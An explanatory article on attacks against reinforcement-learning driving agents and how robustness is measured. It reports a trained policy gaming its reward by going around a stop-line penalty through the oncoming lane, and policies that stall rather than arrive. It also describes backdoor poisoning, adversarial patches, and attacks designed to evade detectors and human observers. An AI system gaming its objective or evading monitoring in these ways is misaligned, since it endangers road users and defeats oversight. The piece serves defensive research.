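# Adversarial robustness of reinforcement learning agents in autonomous driving

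## What is a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning, and how can it be attacked?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and changes so that well-rated actions become more likely. Developers have used it for board games and robots, and now use it for driving software. A driving agent is the complete system that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking. It contains a policy, the learned function that maps observations to actions, which in current work is a neural network.

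A driving agent trained by reinforcement learning can drive well in ordinary traffic but fail badly when someone interferes. An adversary is a person or program that chooses disturbances to make the agent fail, for instance by corrupting a sensor reading or steering another car into the agent's path. Adversarial robustness is the agent's ability to avoid harm and reach its destination despite these disturbances. A car that brakes to a halt at every odd sensor reading may avoid harm, but it won't reach its destination.

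Most of the research takes place in simulators, because learning to drive by reinforcement learning takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). One of the two policies in their paper, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, went through 57 years of simulated driving and the other through 630, each within 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor.

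### One left turn, step by step

In an unprotected left turn, a car has no green arrow and must cross oncoming traffic that has not been stopped for it. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) both test their agents on this manoeuvre in SUMO, a traffic simulator that moves vehicles along lanes.

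The *state* is the full condition of the intersection at one moment, including the position and speed of every vehicle. The agent receives only part of it, the *observation*, which consists of 26 numbers. Two are the agent's own speed and heading. The other 24 give the distance, direction, speed and direction of travel of each of six neighbours within 200 metres, one each to the front, rear, front-left, rear-left, front-right and rear-right. The observation may leave out other vehicles, such as the second car in an oncoming queue.

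The *action* is a single number, an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s², so the policy does not steer. A car moving at the task's top speed of 15 m/s stops in about two seconds if it brakes at the lower limit.

After each action the agent receives a *reward*:

r = v / v_max − c

Here v is the car's current speed, v_max is 15 m/s, and c equals 1 if the car has collided and 0 otherwise. One attempt at the turn is an *episode*, and it lasts at most 30 steps. Training aims at the *discounted return*, the sum of all the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

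R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Both studies set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a reward at the thirtieth step counts about three quarters as much as the same reward at the first step.

A car that holds 12 m/s for all 30 steps earns 0.8 at each step, for a discounted return of about 20.8. A car that never moves earns 0. A car that drives at 12 m/s and crashes on the tenth step earns about 6.7, assuming the crash ends the episode. Crashing therefore scores higher than standing still, a ranking nobody would accept on a real street. The crashed car's return is about 14 points lower than that of the car that completes all 30 steps. The collision penalty accounts for less than one of those points, and the rest is speed reward the car would have earned after the tenth step.

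The return that training maximises only approximates good driving, so a policy can earn a high return without driving well. Sisask and colleagues saw this in policies they had trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the intersection. The policy learned to go around it through the oncoming lane. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected happened this way, without any adversary.

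A driving policy starts out accelerating and braking at random. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. Most algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return still to come, which lets them evaluate an action long before the episode ends. The critic's estimate for a particular action in a particular situation is called a Q-value. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic), two algorithms that recur throughout this literature, both use a critic.

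Testing uses simpler measures than the return. The success rate is the share of runs in which the car reaches the target lane without a collision, and the collision rate is the share in which it collides. The remaining runs are non-arrivals, in which the car neither collides nor reaches the target lane. Fan and colleagues compute their rates over 200 runs, while Wei and colleagues use 500 runs for each of several independently trained copies of the policy. "Clean conditions" means that no adversary is present.

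### Where an adversary can act

A perturbation is any change that an adversary, or the environment, makes to what the agent observes, does or meets on the road. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, sort attacks by the link they strike in the chain from observation to action to next state. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, also cover attacks on training. Put together and applied to the left turn, the attack points look like this:

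| Attack point | What the adversary changes | Example in the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The values that reach the policy | An oncoming car 40 m away registers as 50 m away |
| Actions and actuators | The command on its way to the motor or brakes | The policy orders −6 m/s² and the car delivers −4 |
| Road and vehicle dynamics | How the car responds to a given command | Oil on the road lengthens the braking distance |
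| Other road users | The traffic itself | An oncoming driver speeds up just as the agent starts to turn |
| Training data | What the policy learns in the first place | The policy learns to misbehave whenever a yellow car approaches |

The first row differs in kind from the fourth. It describes a false observation, which changes what the agent observes but not the traffic situation. If an adversary falsifies the distance to an oncoming car 40 metres away, the car is still 40 metres away. Schott and colleagues point out that such a change can affect the rest of the run only if it changes the policy's decision at that step. An oncoming driver who really does speed up is a real hazard, because this changes the traffic situation whether or not the policy reacts.

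Timing also matters for attacks on the surrounding traffic. Schott and colleagues distinguish an adversary that moves the other vehicles after the agent has chosen its action, but before the action takes effect, from one that moves them after it takes effect. The first adversary makes the agent act on outdated positions, while the second lets it observe the new positions before it decides again, which is a much fairer test of driving.

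How an adversary can attack an agent also depends on the agent's input. The left-turn policy receives no camera images, only 26 numbers that represent the output of a perception system. Under clean conditions, the simulator supplies these numbers without error. To alter them, an adversary would have to break into the car's internal data or deceive its sensors precisely enough to produce the intended errors, and both are difficult. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents of this sort, which work on a processed description of the scene, from end-to-end agents, which learn to drive from raw sensor data. If an agent drives from camera images, an adversary can attack it from outside the car. Demontis and colleagues describe adversarial patches, which are printed stickers that an adversary places in the scene without touching the sensors.

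Small errors at the actuators can be enough to stop a policy from working. During training, Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complicated vehicle dynamics, because they steered too much or too little. An adversary would choose the most harmful factors instead of random ones, and could also alter the road surface. Wei and colleagues cite an attack by Pan and colleagues in which a learned adversary manipulates road friction and bumps.

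Attacks on training data are called poisoning. In an example from Demontis and colleagues, a car responds normally to familiar traffic signs and behaves strangely only when it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. An attacker has planted that response through the training data, and watching the car in ordinary driving would not reveal it. The attacks discussed from here on target agents that have already finished training.

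### What the adversary knows, wants and may change

In a white-box attack the adversary knows everything about the agent, including its network's weights, while in a black-box attack it knows nothing about the agent's internals. Demontis and colleagues call anything in between grey-box, but Schott and colleagues count limited knowledge as black-box too, so papers can label the same attack differently. An adversary without access to the agent's internals can still train a substitute agent, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the real target. Attacks often transfer from one network to another, especially when both have learned similar tasks in similar environments.

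The adversaries in the two left-turn studies are white-box, since they compute their perturbations through the policy network itself, which few real attackers could do. The usual justification, which Demontis and colleagues also give, is that a white-box test lets designers see the worst case. But a weak attack can miss the worst case, so a policy that survives one may still fail against a stronger white-box attack developed later.

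Adversaries also differ in their goals. An adversary can aim to minimise the agent's return. In the left turn, most of the return comes from speed, so an adversary with this goal can score well by slowing the car down. Fan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues instead give their adversary a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so it searches for crashes rather than ways to keep the car stopped.

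How much may it change? If o is the true observation and δ the perturbation, the agent receives o′ = o + δ, and the standard limit is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

No single input value may change by more than ε, the perturbation bound, but all 26 values may change at once. Fan and colleagues test bounds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 and let the adversary attack at every step. Wei and colleagues test bounds up to 0.07, but their adversary can attack at no more than 5 of the 30 steps and must choose which ones.

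The value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the inputs. An ε of 0.05 is five centimetres if the policy receives distances in metres, but ten metres if it receives them as fractions of a 200-metre range. Ten metres is a large error when another car is approaching. A small ε also doesn't determine whether anyone would notice the attack. Passengers don't see the 26 input numbers, but an automatic detector might notice a change in them.

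In an open-loop test, researchers feed recorded data to the agent and compare its outputs. They can see that a false observation turned braking into acceleration, but not whether the car would have hit anything. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what it observes next. A car that brakes late is closer to oncoming traffic at the next step and has fewer good options, and small errors can add up to a crash over many steps. The left-turn task is closed-loop, and the surrounding vehicles respond to the traffic around them by following driving rules built into SUMO.

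The meaning of "open-loop" also varies. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) applies the term to simulations that replay recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car under test. Some benchmarks replay traffic this way but let the tested car move freely. These tests are closed-loop in the sense used here because the car's own motion changes its view, but they are weak tests because a replayed driver will run straight into a car that has stopped in an unexpected place.

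### Reinforcement learning in driving in late 2026

Reinforcement learning came late to autonomous driving. The planner, the part of a driving system that decides where the car goes, has traditionally followed hand-written rules or learned to imitate human drivers, according to Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*. In 2025, the V-Max researchers still described imitation as the dominant approach and reinforcement learning as underused. The argument for reinforcement learning is that human drivers seldom get into serious trouble, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get out of it. A policy trained to imitate them therefore has little to guide it once it drifts off the recorded path.

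One current use of reinforcement learning is to train a planner from scratch in simulation. OpenGigaflow, a joint release by the car supplier Valeo and two research groups, does this by self-play, in which copies of one policy learn by driving among each other. It is a research tool, as are the policies from Tartu, which their developers hope to put in a real car in that city. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) is closer to use on the road. Its developers first train a planner that receives a perfect description of the scene, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. They then train a second model to reproduce that planner's trajectories from camera images alone, so the second model learns by imitating a reinforcement-learned planner instead of a human. The published scores come from benchmarks, although the developers also mention a self-play version that they use for real-world deployment.

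The other use is post-training, where developers use rewards to refine a large driving model that has already learned from data. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter model that the company offers to developers of self-driving cars. According to NVIDIA, closed-loop reinforcement learning improved the model's driving performance by 48.9% over the best version without it, but this figure does not measure resistance to attack.

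Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) operates on public roads with a human driver who must watch it. The release notes for version 14.3, reproduced by the news site Electrek, list an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage in the training of its network, and Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026) shows the same line in the notes of 1 August. Tesla's *Article 39* page, which explains how the system departs from a regulation on driver assistance, describes the same network as imitating good human driving. Both descriptions can be true if reinforcement learning refines behaviour learned by imitation, but Tesla does not say how much each contributes.

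Waymo's cars carry passengers without a human driver. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that Waymo trains its driving software with reinforcement learning in simulation, using rewards and penalties, and also draws on lessons from its real-world driving. Waymo's two posts describe a separate onboard layer, which the left-turn agents lack, that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. An adversary who fools the model still has to get the resulting trajectory past that check. Neither post reports results under deliberate attack.

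## Which disturbances should the agent ignore, and which should it react to?

An agent is waiting to turn left. An oncoming car is 40 m away and approaching at 10 m/s, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. The agent needs 3 seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and its policy is to turn only if it has at least 3.7 seconds, so it turns. Now suppose the reported gap is 35 m instead of 40 m.

If the reading is false, the car is still 40 m away and the right action is the same as before. A policy that uses the reading will calculate 3.5 seconds and wait unnecessarily.

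The other driver could also have sped up. After two seconds of accelerating at 2.5 m/s², the car has covered 5 m more than it otherwise would have, and it now moves at 15 m/s. It will arrive in 2.3 seconds, when the agent would still be in the lane, so the agent has to wait.

A policy trained only to keep its action constant turns in both cases and gets hit in the second. A policy that reacts to every reading waits in both, so an adversary who can shorten the reported gap could keep it at the junction indefinitely. The adversary could also hide the car's real acceleration by reporting a gap of 40 m and a speed of 10 m/s, and the policy would then drive into the car's path.

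The agent can tell the two cases apart by the car's speed, which is 10 m/s if only the distance is false and 15 m/s if the driver really accelerated. But the adversary in the left-turn studies can alter all 26 input numbers at once. If its perturbation bound lets it falsify the speed too, the two cases give the policy identical inputs, so it can't respond to them differently. More training won't solve this. The agent needs other information, such as earlier readings or a second sensor.

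### Training a policy to hold still

Both left-turn studies train their agents to respond to a perturbed observation much as they would to the true one. Wei and colleagues write this as a limit on the average, over all attacked steps, of

D_KL( π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o′) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the policy's distribution over accelerations given the true observation o with its distribution given the perturbed observation o′. Fan and colleagues use a similar constraint and add a second one for clean observations that steers the agent away from actions the adversary's critic rates as likely to end in a collision.

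In this training, o and o′ differ only because of a false reading, so the agent is always right to keep its action unchanged. But the network's input doesn't show whether a reading is true or false. If the network learns to treat a false 35 m like a true 40 m, it will also tend to treat a true 35 m like a true 40 m. The reward counteracts this tendency, because the agent loses return whenever it hits a real car. The final policy's behavior depends on the balance between these two effects.

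*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, a more selective method for training agents that play video games and control simulated robots. For agents that pick the action with the highest Q-value, RADIAL computes the range of Q-values that each action could have under any perturbation within the bound. If the lowest value for the preferred action is above the highest value for every other action, no such perturbation can change the choice. Where the ranges overlap, training penalises the overlap in proportion to how much worse the other action is. The policy may therefore still switch between two actions that are about equally good, but training discourages it from switching to a much worse one. RADIAL still assumes that every input within the bound of a reading describes the same situation, which isn't true of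 the two cars above.

Image classification offers the clearest evidence of what happens when that assumption fails. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a classifier overly sensitive if it changes its answer when the meaning of the image has stayed the same, and overly invariant if it keeps its answer when the meaning has changed. They altered handwritten digits, within a fixed bound per pixel, until people read a different digit. One classifier was proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any perturbation of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with human readers only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label, which was now wrong for most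 of these images.

They also trained a series of classifiers against increasingly large perturbations. The more robust a classifier was in the usual sense, the more often it missed a real change of digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that robust classifiers do worse on such images than undefended ones. In the 2020 experiments, adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

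In the left turn, the smallest change from a 40 m gap that matters is 3 m, because the policy's limit of 3.7 seconds corresponds to a gap of 37 m at 10 m/s. A policy that acted the same for every gap within 10 m of 40 m would turn in front of a car 30 m away, which would arrive just as the agent left the lane. Unlike a digit classifier, which chooses between ten labels, a driving policy can adjust its acceleration gradually. But a bound wider than the margin for a safe decision still requires the policy to ignore changes it should react to.

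### Why a small number can mean an invisible change

The perturbation bound comes from research on images, where it is meant to keep changes too small to notice. A typical digital image stores brightness in 256 levels, so a bound of 1/255 lets the adversary move each pixel by one level. Such an attack can still work because the adversary can change thousands of pixels at once, each in the most harmful direction, and the network adds up the effects. In an artificial task that Tramèr and colleagues analyse, the change per input needed to fool an ordinary classifier shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. An image of 84 by 84 pixels would then need only about a sixteenth of the change per input that a list of 26 numbers needs. Real networks won't follow this rule exactly, but it helps explain why attacks on images can use such small changes.

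Even for images, the bound doesn't reliably separate changes that alter the meaning from changes that don't. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with faint random noise added. Both are the same overall distance from the original in pixel values. They prove that a distance measure that always matched human judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding the closest labelled example.

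When the observation is a list of distances and speeds, the bound is an even poorer measure of what anyone would notice. An ε of 0.05 allows an error of 10 m in distances scaled to 200 m. If the policy receives speeds as fractions of 15 m/s and headings as fractions of a full circle, the same ε allows errors of 0.75 m/s and 18 degrees, and all three errors count as equally large. The adversary could easily fake the missing 5 m from the opening example, but faking the extra 5 m/s would take a bound of 0.33. With this scaling, a policy that used speed could still tell the two cars apart.

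A perturbation can also be perceptible to one observer and not to another. The observer might be a person looking at the camera image, an automatic detector checking the data stream, a pedestrian walking past a strange poster, or a passenger who feels the car brake.

### Korkmaz's challenge to adversarial training

In 2023, researchers commonly called a policy robust if it withstood small worst-case changes to its input images. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested whether such policies also withstood ordinary changes that require no knowledge of the policy. The agents played Atari games from screen images. Korkmaz rotated the images by a few degrees, shifted them by a pixel or two, blurred them, changed their brightness and contrast, tilted the perspective or added compression artefacts.

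The first experiment used ordinary policies on five games: BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot. The simple changes hurt the scores about as much as a standard white-box attack, and often more. They were also often harder to see, as measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people. In Pong, the policy lost its entire score to a slight blur with an LPIPS distance of 0.04, while the white-box attack did about the same damage at 0.61. But in BankHeist, the blur was more visible than the attack.

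The second experiment, on BankHeist and Pong only, compared ordinary policies with ones adversarially trained using either RADIAL or an earlier method, SA-DDQN. At the strengths carried over from the first experiment, nearly every policy collapsed, so these results hardly separate them. The clearest exception favours adversarial training, since blurring BankHeist lowered the SA-DDQN policy's score by 0.3% and the ordinary policy's by 98%. Korkmaz's main conclusion rests on a further test that varied the strength of each change. Over a wide range of brightness shifts, the adversarially trained policy lost almost all of its score and the ordinary one almost none. Korkmaz argues that worst-case perturbations mostly add fine-grained detail to an image, so training against them does little to protect against broad changes such as brightness.

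Korkmaz tested only false observations. A brighter or slightly rotated screen leaves the game itself unchanged, so the agent should ignore the difference. The adversarially trained policies failed because they were too sensitive to a kind of change they had not trained on. This result is sometimes read as evidence that robust policies miss real hazards, which Korkmaz did not test. Oversensitivity is a separate problem from the excessive invariance in the digit experiments, and a policy could have both.

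Korkmaz's 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restates the conclusion more strongly but adds no new experiments. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) partly replies to Korkmaz. It credits Korkmaz as the only earlier researcher to point out this limit of norm bounds for attacks on reinforcement learning, but argues that rotations and shifts don't change anything that matters to the task, so a newer defence can clean them up or a person can spot them. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested this in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, where an undefended policy scores 34.1 without an attack. With a defence that cleans each image before the policy uses it, the agent still scored about 27 under a one-degree rotation or a one-pixel shift. These results don't refute Korkmaz's comparison,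 because they come from a different defence and the brightness experiment wasn't rerun.

### Changing what the image means

Sun and colleagues then built an attack, SHIFT, that does change what the image means. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They first train the model on clean recordings to generate the next camera frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, each denoising step also nudges the image towards one that makes the policy choose a bad action for the real situation, as measured by the policy's own Q-values. Another network, trained only on clean frames, corrects anything that looks unnatural. The adversary needs access to the policy, its defences and the true camera image at every moment.

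SHIFT has two versions. In an example from the driving simulator AirSim, a car approaches a crosswalk with people on it. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the real recent history, removing the pedestrians but keeping the street. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the agent already received, building up an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

In AirSim, when the adversary attacked at every step, the undefended policy's average return fell from 40.3 to 9.8 under SHIFT-O and to 6.2 under SHIFT-I. Two defences that use diffusion models to recover the true image kept about half of the original return against SHIFT-O, but scored no more than 6.2 against SHIFT-I. Each figure is an average of only ten closed-loop runs, which in some cases varied widely. The figures are also returns, so they don't measure how many pedestrians the car would have hit.

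In Freeway, SHIFT-O did more damage than visible pixel noise, which left every object in place, even though SHIFT-O altered the image less by every similarity measure in the comparison. A pedestrian or a distant car fills only a small part of the frame, so removing one can change the traffic greatly while altering little of the image.

Sun and colleagues propose that attacks on image-based agents face a three-way trade-off, which they call a trilemma. An adversary would like to change the meaning of the scene, stay consistent with what the agent saw a moment ago, and stay close to what is really there. According to them, current attacks manage only two of the three:

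| Attack | Changes the meaning | Fits the agent's recent observations | Stays close to the real scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small norm-bounded noise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Korkmaz's rotations and shifts | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Only partly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two rows suggest different ways to catch the attack. A detector that tracks pedestrians across frames could flag one that vanishes. The imaginary drive has no such gap, but a single true image would expose it. The trilemma has held for the attacks tested so far but is unproven, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could satisfy all three conditions.

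### Staying undetectable over time

SHIFT-I resembles an earlier idea from Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*. Their adversary doesn't limit the size of each change. It limits how much the agent's whole sequence of observations and actions differs, statistically, from a normal one:

minimise the agent's return, subject to D_KL( normal sequences ‖ attacked sequences ) ≤ κ

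The limit κ controls how easily a statistical test could detect the attack. At κ = 0, even the best possible test does no better than guessing.

Their small worked example can be applied to a junction. Suppose the oncoming lane is blocked one third of the time and clear otherwise. An adversary that always reports the opposite fools the agent every time, but the agent then sees a blocked lane two thirds of the time, so simple counting would reveal the attack. A perfect illusory attack reports every blocked lane as clear and half of the clear lanes as blocked. The agent still sees a blocked lane one third of the time, but every lane that really is blocked looks clear. To stay hidden, the adversary has to report the other half of the clear lanes truthfully, which weakens the attack. In the original example, where the reward also depends on the starting state, the agent's expected return falls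 from 1 to 1/6 instead of to 0.

The example has only one step, which makes the attack easier to hide than it would be in traffic. An agent that drives into a blocked lane soon discovers that it is blocked, though perhaps too late. In longer tasks, the adversary can start from a false but plausible situation and generate each later observation using the normal rules of motion, so that the observations are consistent with one another.

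Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. None involves driving, but the agents receive short lists of numbers, much as the left-turn agent does. An automatic detector, set to raise a false alarm 3% of the time, almost always caught earlier kinds of attack but rarely caught illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks easily recognised the earlier attacks as suspicious, but were about as likely to accept a video of an illusory attack as a normal one. With only ten viewers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The adversary also needs to know how the environment normally behaves, and traffic is much harder to model than a pole on a cart.

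### When nobody is looking

Hiding an attack matters only if someone might notice it and act on it. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who puts an adversarial patch on a road, sign or building to make a passing car stop or leave its lane. They assume that a car without a human driver has nobody on board to recognise the patch and take over, so the attacker can make it as conspicuous as necessary.

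This argument is convincing for the few seconds in which the car drives past, but less so for a poster that stays up for weeks, since a resident or road crew might take it down. It also doesn't apply to a system like Tesla's, in which a human driver has to watch the road. But researchers who test only attacks that people can't see will miss some of the easiest ones to carry out against a driverless car.

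Passengers may notice an attack's effect on the ride even if they never see its cause. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) alter camera images only slightly. On daytime scenes, the altered images score 0.96 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. In 87% of those cases, the driving model planned a path that would cause a collision, leave the road or stray too far out of its lane. The test was open-loop, the model was trained by imitation, and each altered image took almost seven seconds to compute, which is far too slow for a moving car. In closed-loop tests, the researchers also recorded whether the car left the road, drifted off its route, hit something or stalled, all of which passengers would notice.

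The left-turn agent can switch from full acceleration to full braking in a single step, and each of these pushes passengers with about three quarters of the force of gravity. Passengers would feel the switch, but they couldn't tell from the feeling alone whether the car had braked for a real pedestrian or a false reading. An attack can cause discomfort and nothing worse if the agent earns reward for comfort and the adversary only minimises the return. An adversary that aims for a collision may cause no discomfort at first. The effect of a slight change in acceleration is often delayed, as Fan and colleagues point out, so the ride may feel normal until the car is already in the path of oncoming traffic.

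## Why is avoiding collisions not enough?

In a test that counts only collisions, an agent that stops at every doubtful reading and never arrives would get an excellent score.

### Two policies under the same attack

Fan and colleagues report a case close to this in their simulated left turn. Two of the policies they attacked came from TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with no defence, and FNI, a method that aims to make driving safer but doesn't take attacks into account. This is how they did without an attack and at a perturbation bound of 0.03:

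| Policy | Attack | Arrived | Collided | Neither | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 74.40% | 22.30% | 3.30% | 13.04 m/s |
| TD3 | ε = 0.03 | 3.38% | 45.25% | 51.37% | 8.20 m/s |
| FNI | None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12.76 m/s |
| FNI | ε = 0.03 | 50.25% | 49.75% | 0% | 13.45 m/s |

Under attack, TD3 has a lower collision rate than FNI, but it almost never completes the turn, while FNI completes it half the time. The collision rates differ by only 4.5 percentage points, and TD3's rate has a reported spread of about 3 points, whereas the arrival rates differ by 47 points.

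In about half of the attacked TD3 runs, the car neither crashed nor got across. Given the mean speed of all the attacked runs, these must have averaged less than 4 m/s if the others averaged their usual 13 m/s, so many of the cars were probably crawling or standing still.

TD3 drove poorly even without an attack. The paper's text puts its success rate in that condition above 90%, but the results table gives 74.4%, so the attack can't account for all of its failures. The attack does account for nearly all of the non-arrivals, which rose from about 3% to 51%. Both adversarially trained policies collided less often than TD3 and arrived more often.

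Measuring how much a policy's actions change under perturbation, another common test, would not have revealed the problem either. When Fan and colleagues applied small perturbations to single observations, TD3's chosen acceleration changed less than that of any other policy except their own. A policy's action can therefore change little at each step even if the policy fails to cross the junction.

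### Arriving before failing

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has a standard way to demand safety and arrival together. Let G be the goal set, which contains every state that counts as arrival, and F the failure set, which contains every state that counts as harm. T is a time limit. The *reach-avoid* objective for a policy π is

J(π) = min over ν of P( t_G ≤ T and t_G < t_F )

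Here t_G and t_F are the times at which the car first enters G and F, and ν is any adversary within the permitted limits. J is the probability that the car arrives in time without failing first, under the adversary that minimizes this probability.

In the left turn, G contains the states in which the car is in the target lane, F contains the collisions, and T is 30 steps. A car that never moves scores 0, the same as a car that always crashes. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) also treats these failures alike, defining the arrival time as infinite if the system leaves the safe set or if it stays safe forever without reaching the target.

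The success rates in the table estimate this probability for one adversary, so apart from sampling error they are at least as high as J. They could be much higher, because the study rewarded its adversary only for collisions. An adversary that earned a point for every run in which FNI didn't arrive would match the reach-avoid objective, and FNI might often stall against it.

J also can't be found by measuring the worst collision rate and the worst non-arrival rate separately and adding them, because the two may come from different attacks. Suppose only two attacks are possible. One causes collisions in 10% of runs and no stalls, and the other causes stalls in 40% of runs and no collisions. The policy arrives in 90% of runs under the first attack and 60% under the second, so J is 60%. Adding the two failure rates would wrongly put J at 50%.

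The reach-avoid problem is older than its use in machine learning. In the version without chance, the task is to find every starting state from which some strategy reaches the target and avoids the obstacles. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) explains that control theorists call this set a capture basin. For systems that move partly at random, Abate and colleagues showed in 2008 how to calculate the probability of reaching a desired set within a time limit, and Summers and Lygeros treated the reach-avoid problem in 2010. The calculation works backwards from the time limit, T, when a state has value 1 if it lies in G and 0 otherwise. One step earlier, the value of a state outside both the target and avoid sets is the highest probability of success that any action can achieve from there, and so on back to the start. *Physics-informed Reinforcement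 Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses the same kind of value, the highest achievable probability of reaching the target before the avoid set. To include an adversary, the calculation also has to assume the most harmful permitted disturbance at every step.

The 2012 paper distinguishes between reaching the target at some time before T and being in it at time T, with no failure at any point up to then. A car that enters the target lane and gets hit a second later can pass the first test but not the second. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) warns that the calculated probability may be too high if the calculation wrongly assumes that the controller knows the true state. An adversary who falsifies the controller's observations makes that assumption false.

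### The freezing robot problem

Robots can stall even without an adversary. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and *Unfreezing the robot* by Trautman and Krause studies it in robots moving through dense crowds.

Suppose a robot has to cross a square 16 metres wide while two people walk towards it. The robot can't predict where they will go, so it avoids everywhere they could be. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, each person could be anywhere in a circle of radius 4.2 metres after three seconds. Side by side, the two circles cover the whole width of the square. No path is certain to be free, so the robot stops, although there is plenty of room.

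*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot can freeze even if it predicts exactly where everyone will go. In a dense crowd, every path may be blocked if nobody reacts to the robot. People get through because others make room for them, but a planner that treats everyone else's path as fixed doesn't account for this. Drivers who merge into heavy traffic rely on the same kind of cooperation.

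Some researchers therefore measure freezing directly. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, identifies the zone where the robot could get stuck or get in people's way, and steers the robot around it. The team combined this method with a collision-avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning and tested it in simulation and on small wheeled robots indoors. In difficult scenes, the robots froze over 80% less often than with earlier methods, and the success rate rose by up to 50%.

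An adversary can exploit both kinds of planner. A planner that allows for every possibility will stop the car if false readings make other road users look less predictable, and one that expects cooperation can collide with someone who refuses to give way.

### Stopped cars on real streets

People have already stopped driverless taxis without needing to know anything about the software. In *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (July 2023), Taylor reported that the activist group Safe Street Rebel was disabling the two companies' cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. One organiser told NPR, in a story on KQED, that the group liked the image of an expensive car "being disabled by a common traffic cone". Waymo and Cruise answered their critics by saying that their vehicles were far safer than human drivers, according to the same story on LAist. The comparison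 covered deaths and serious injuries, so it didn't address the complaint that the cars block streets.

A cone on the hood works much like a false observation, because the road ahead stays clear. A man in Denver has used cones as real obstacles. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how he pulls his Toyota in front of a Waymo, places cones around it and throws eggs at it. The cars treat the cones as no-go zones. Police count about 30 eggings since Waymo began service there in September 2026, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf). In early December, officials were still considering whether he had committed a crime.

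The largest stoppage on record, in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, involved no adversary. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote human assistant to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). From about 5 pm, however, requests far exceeded the usual volume and answers took longer, so some cars waited at the junction. Waymo suspended the service just before 6 pm.

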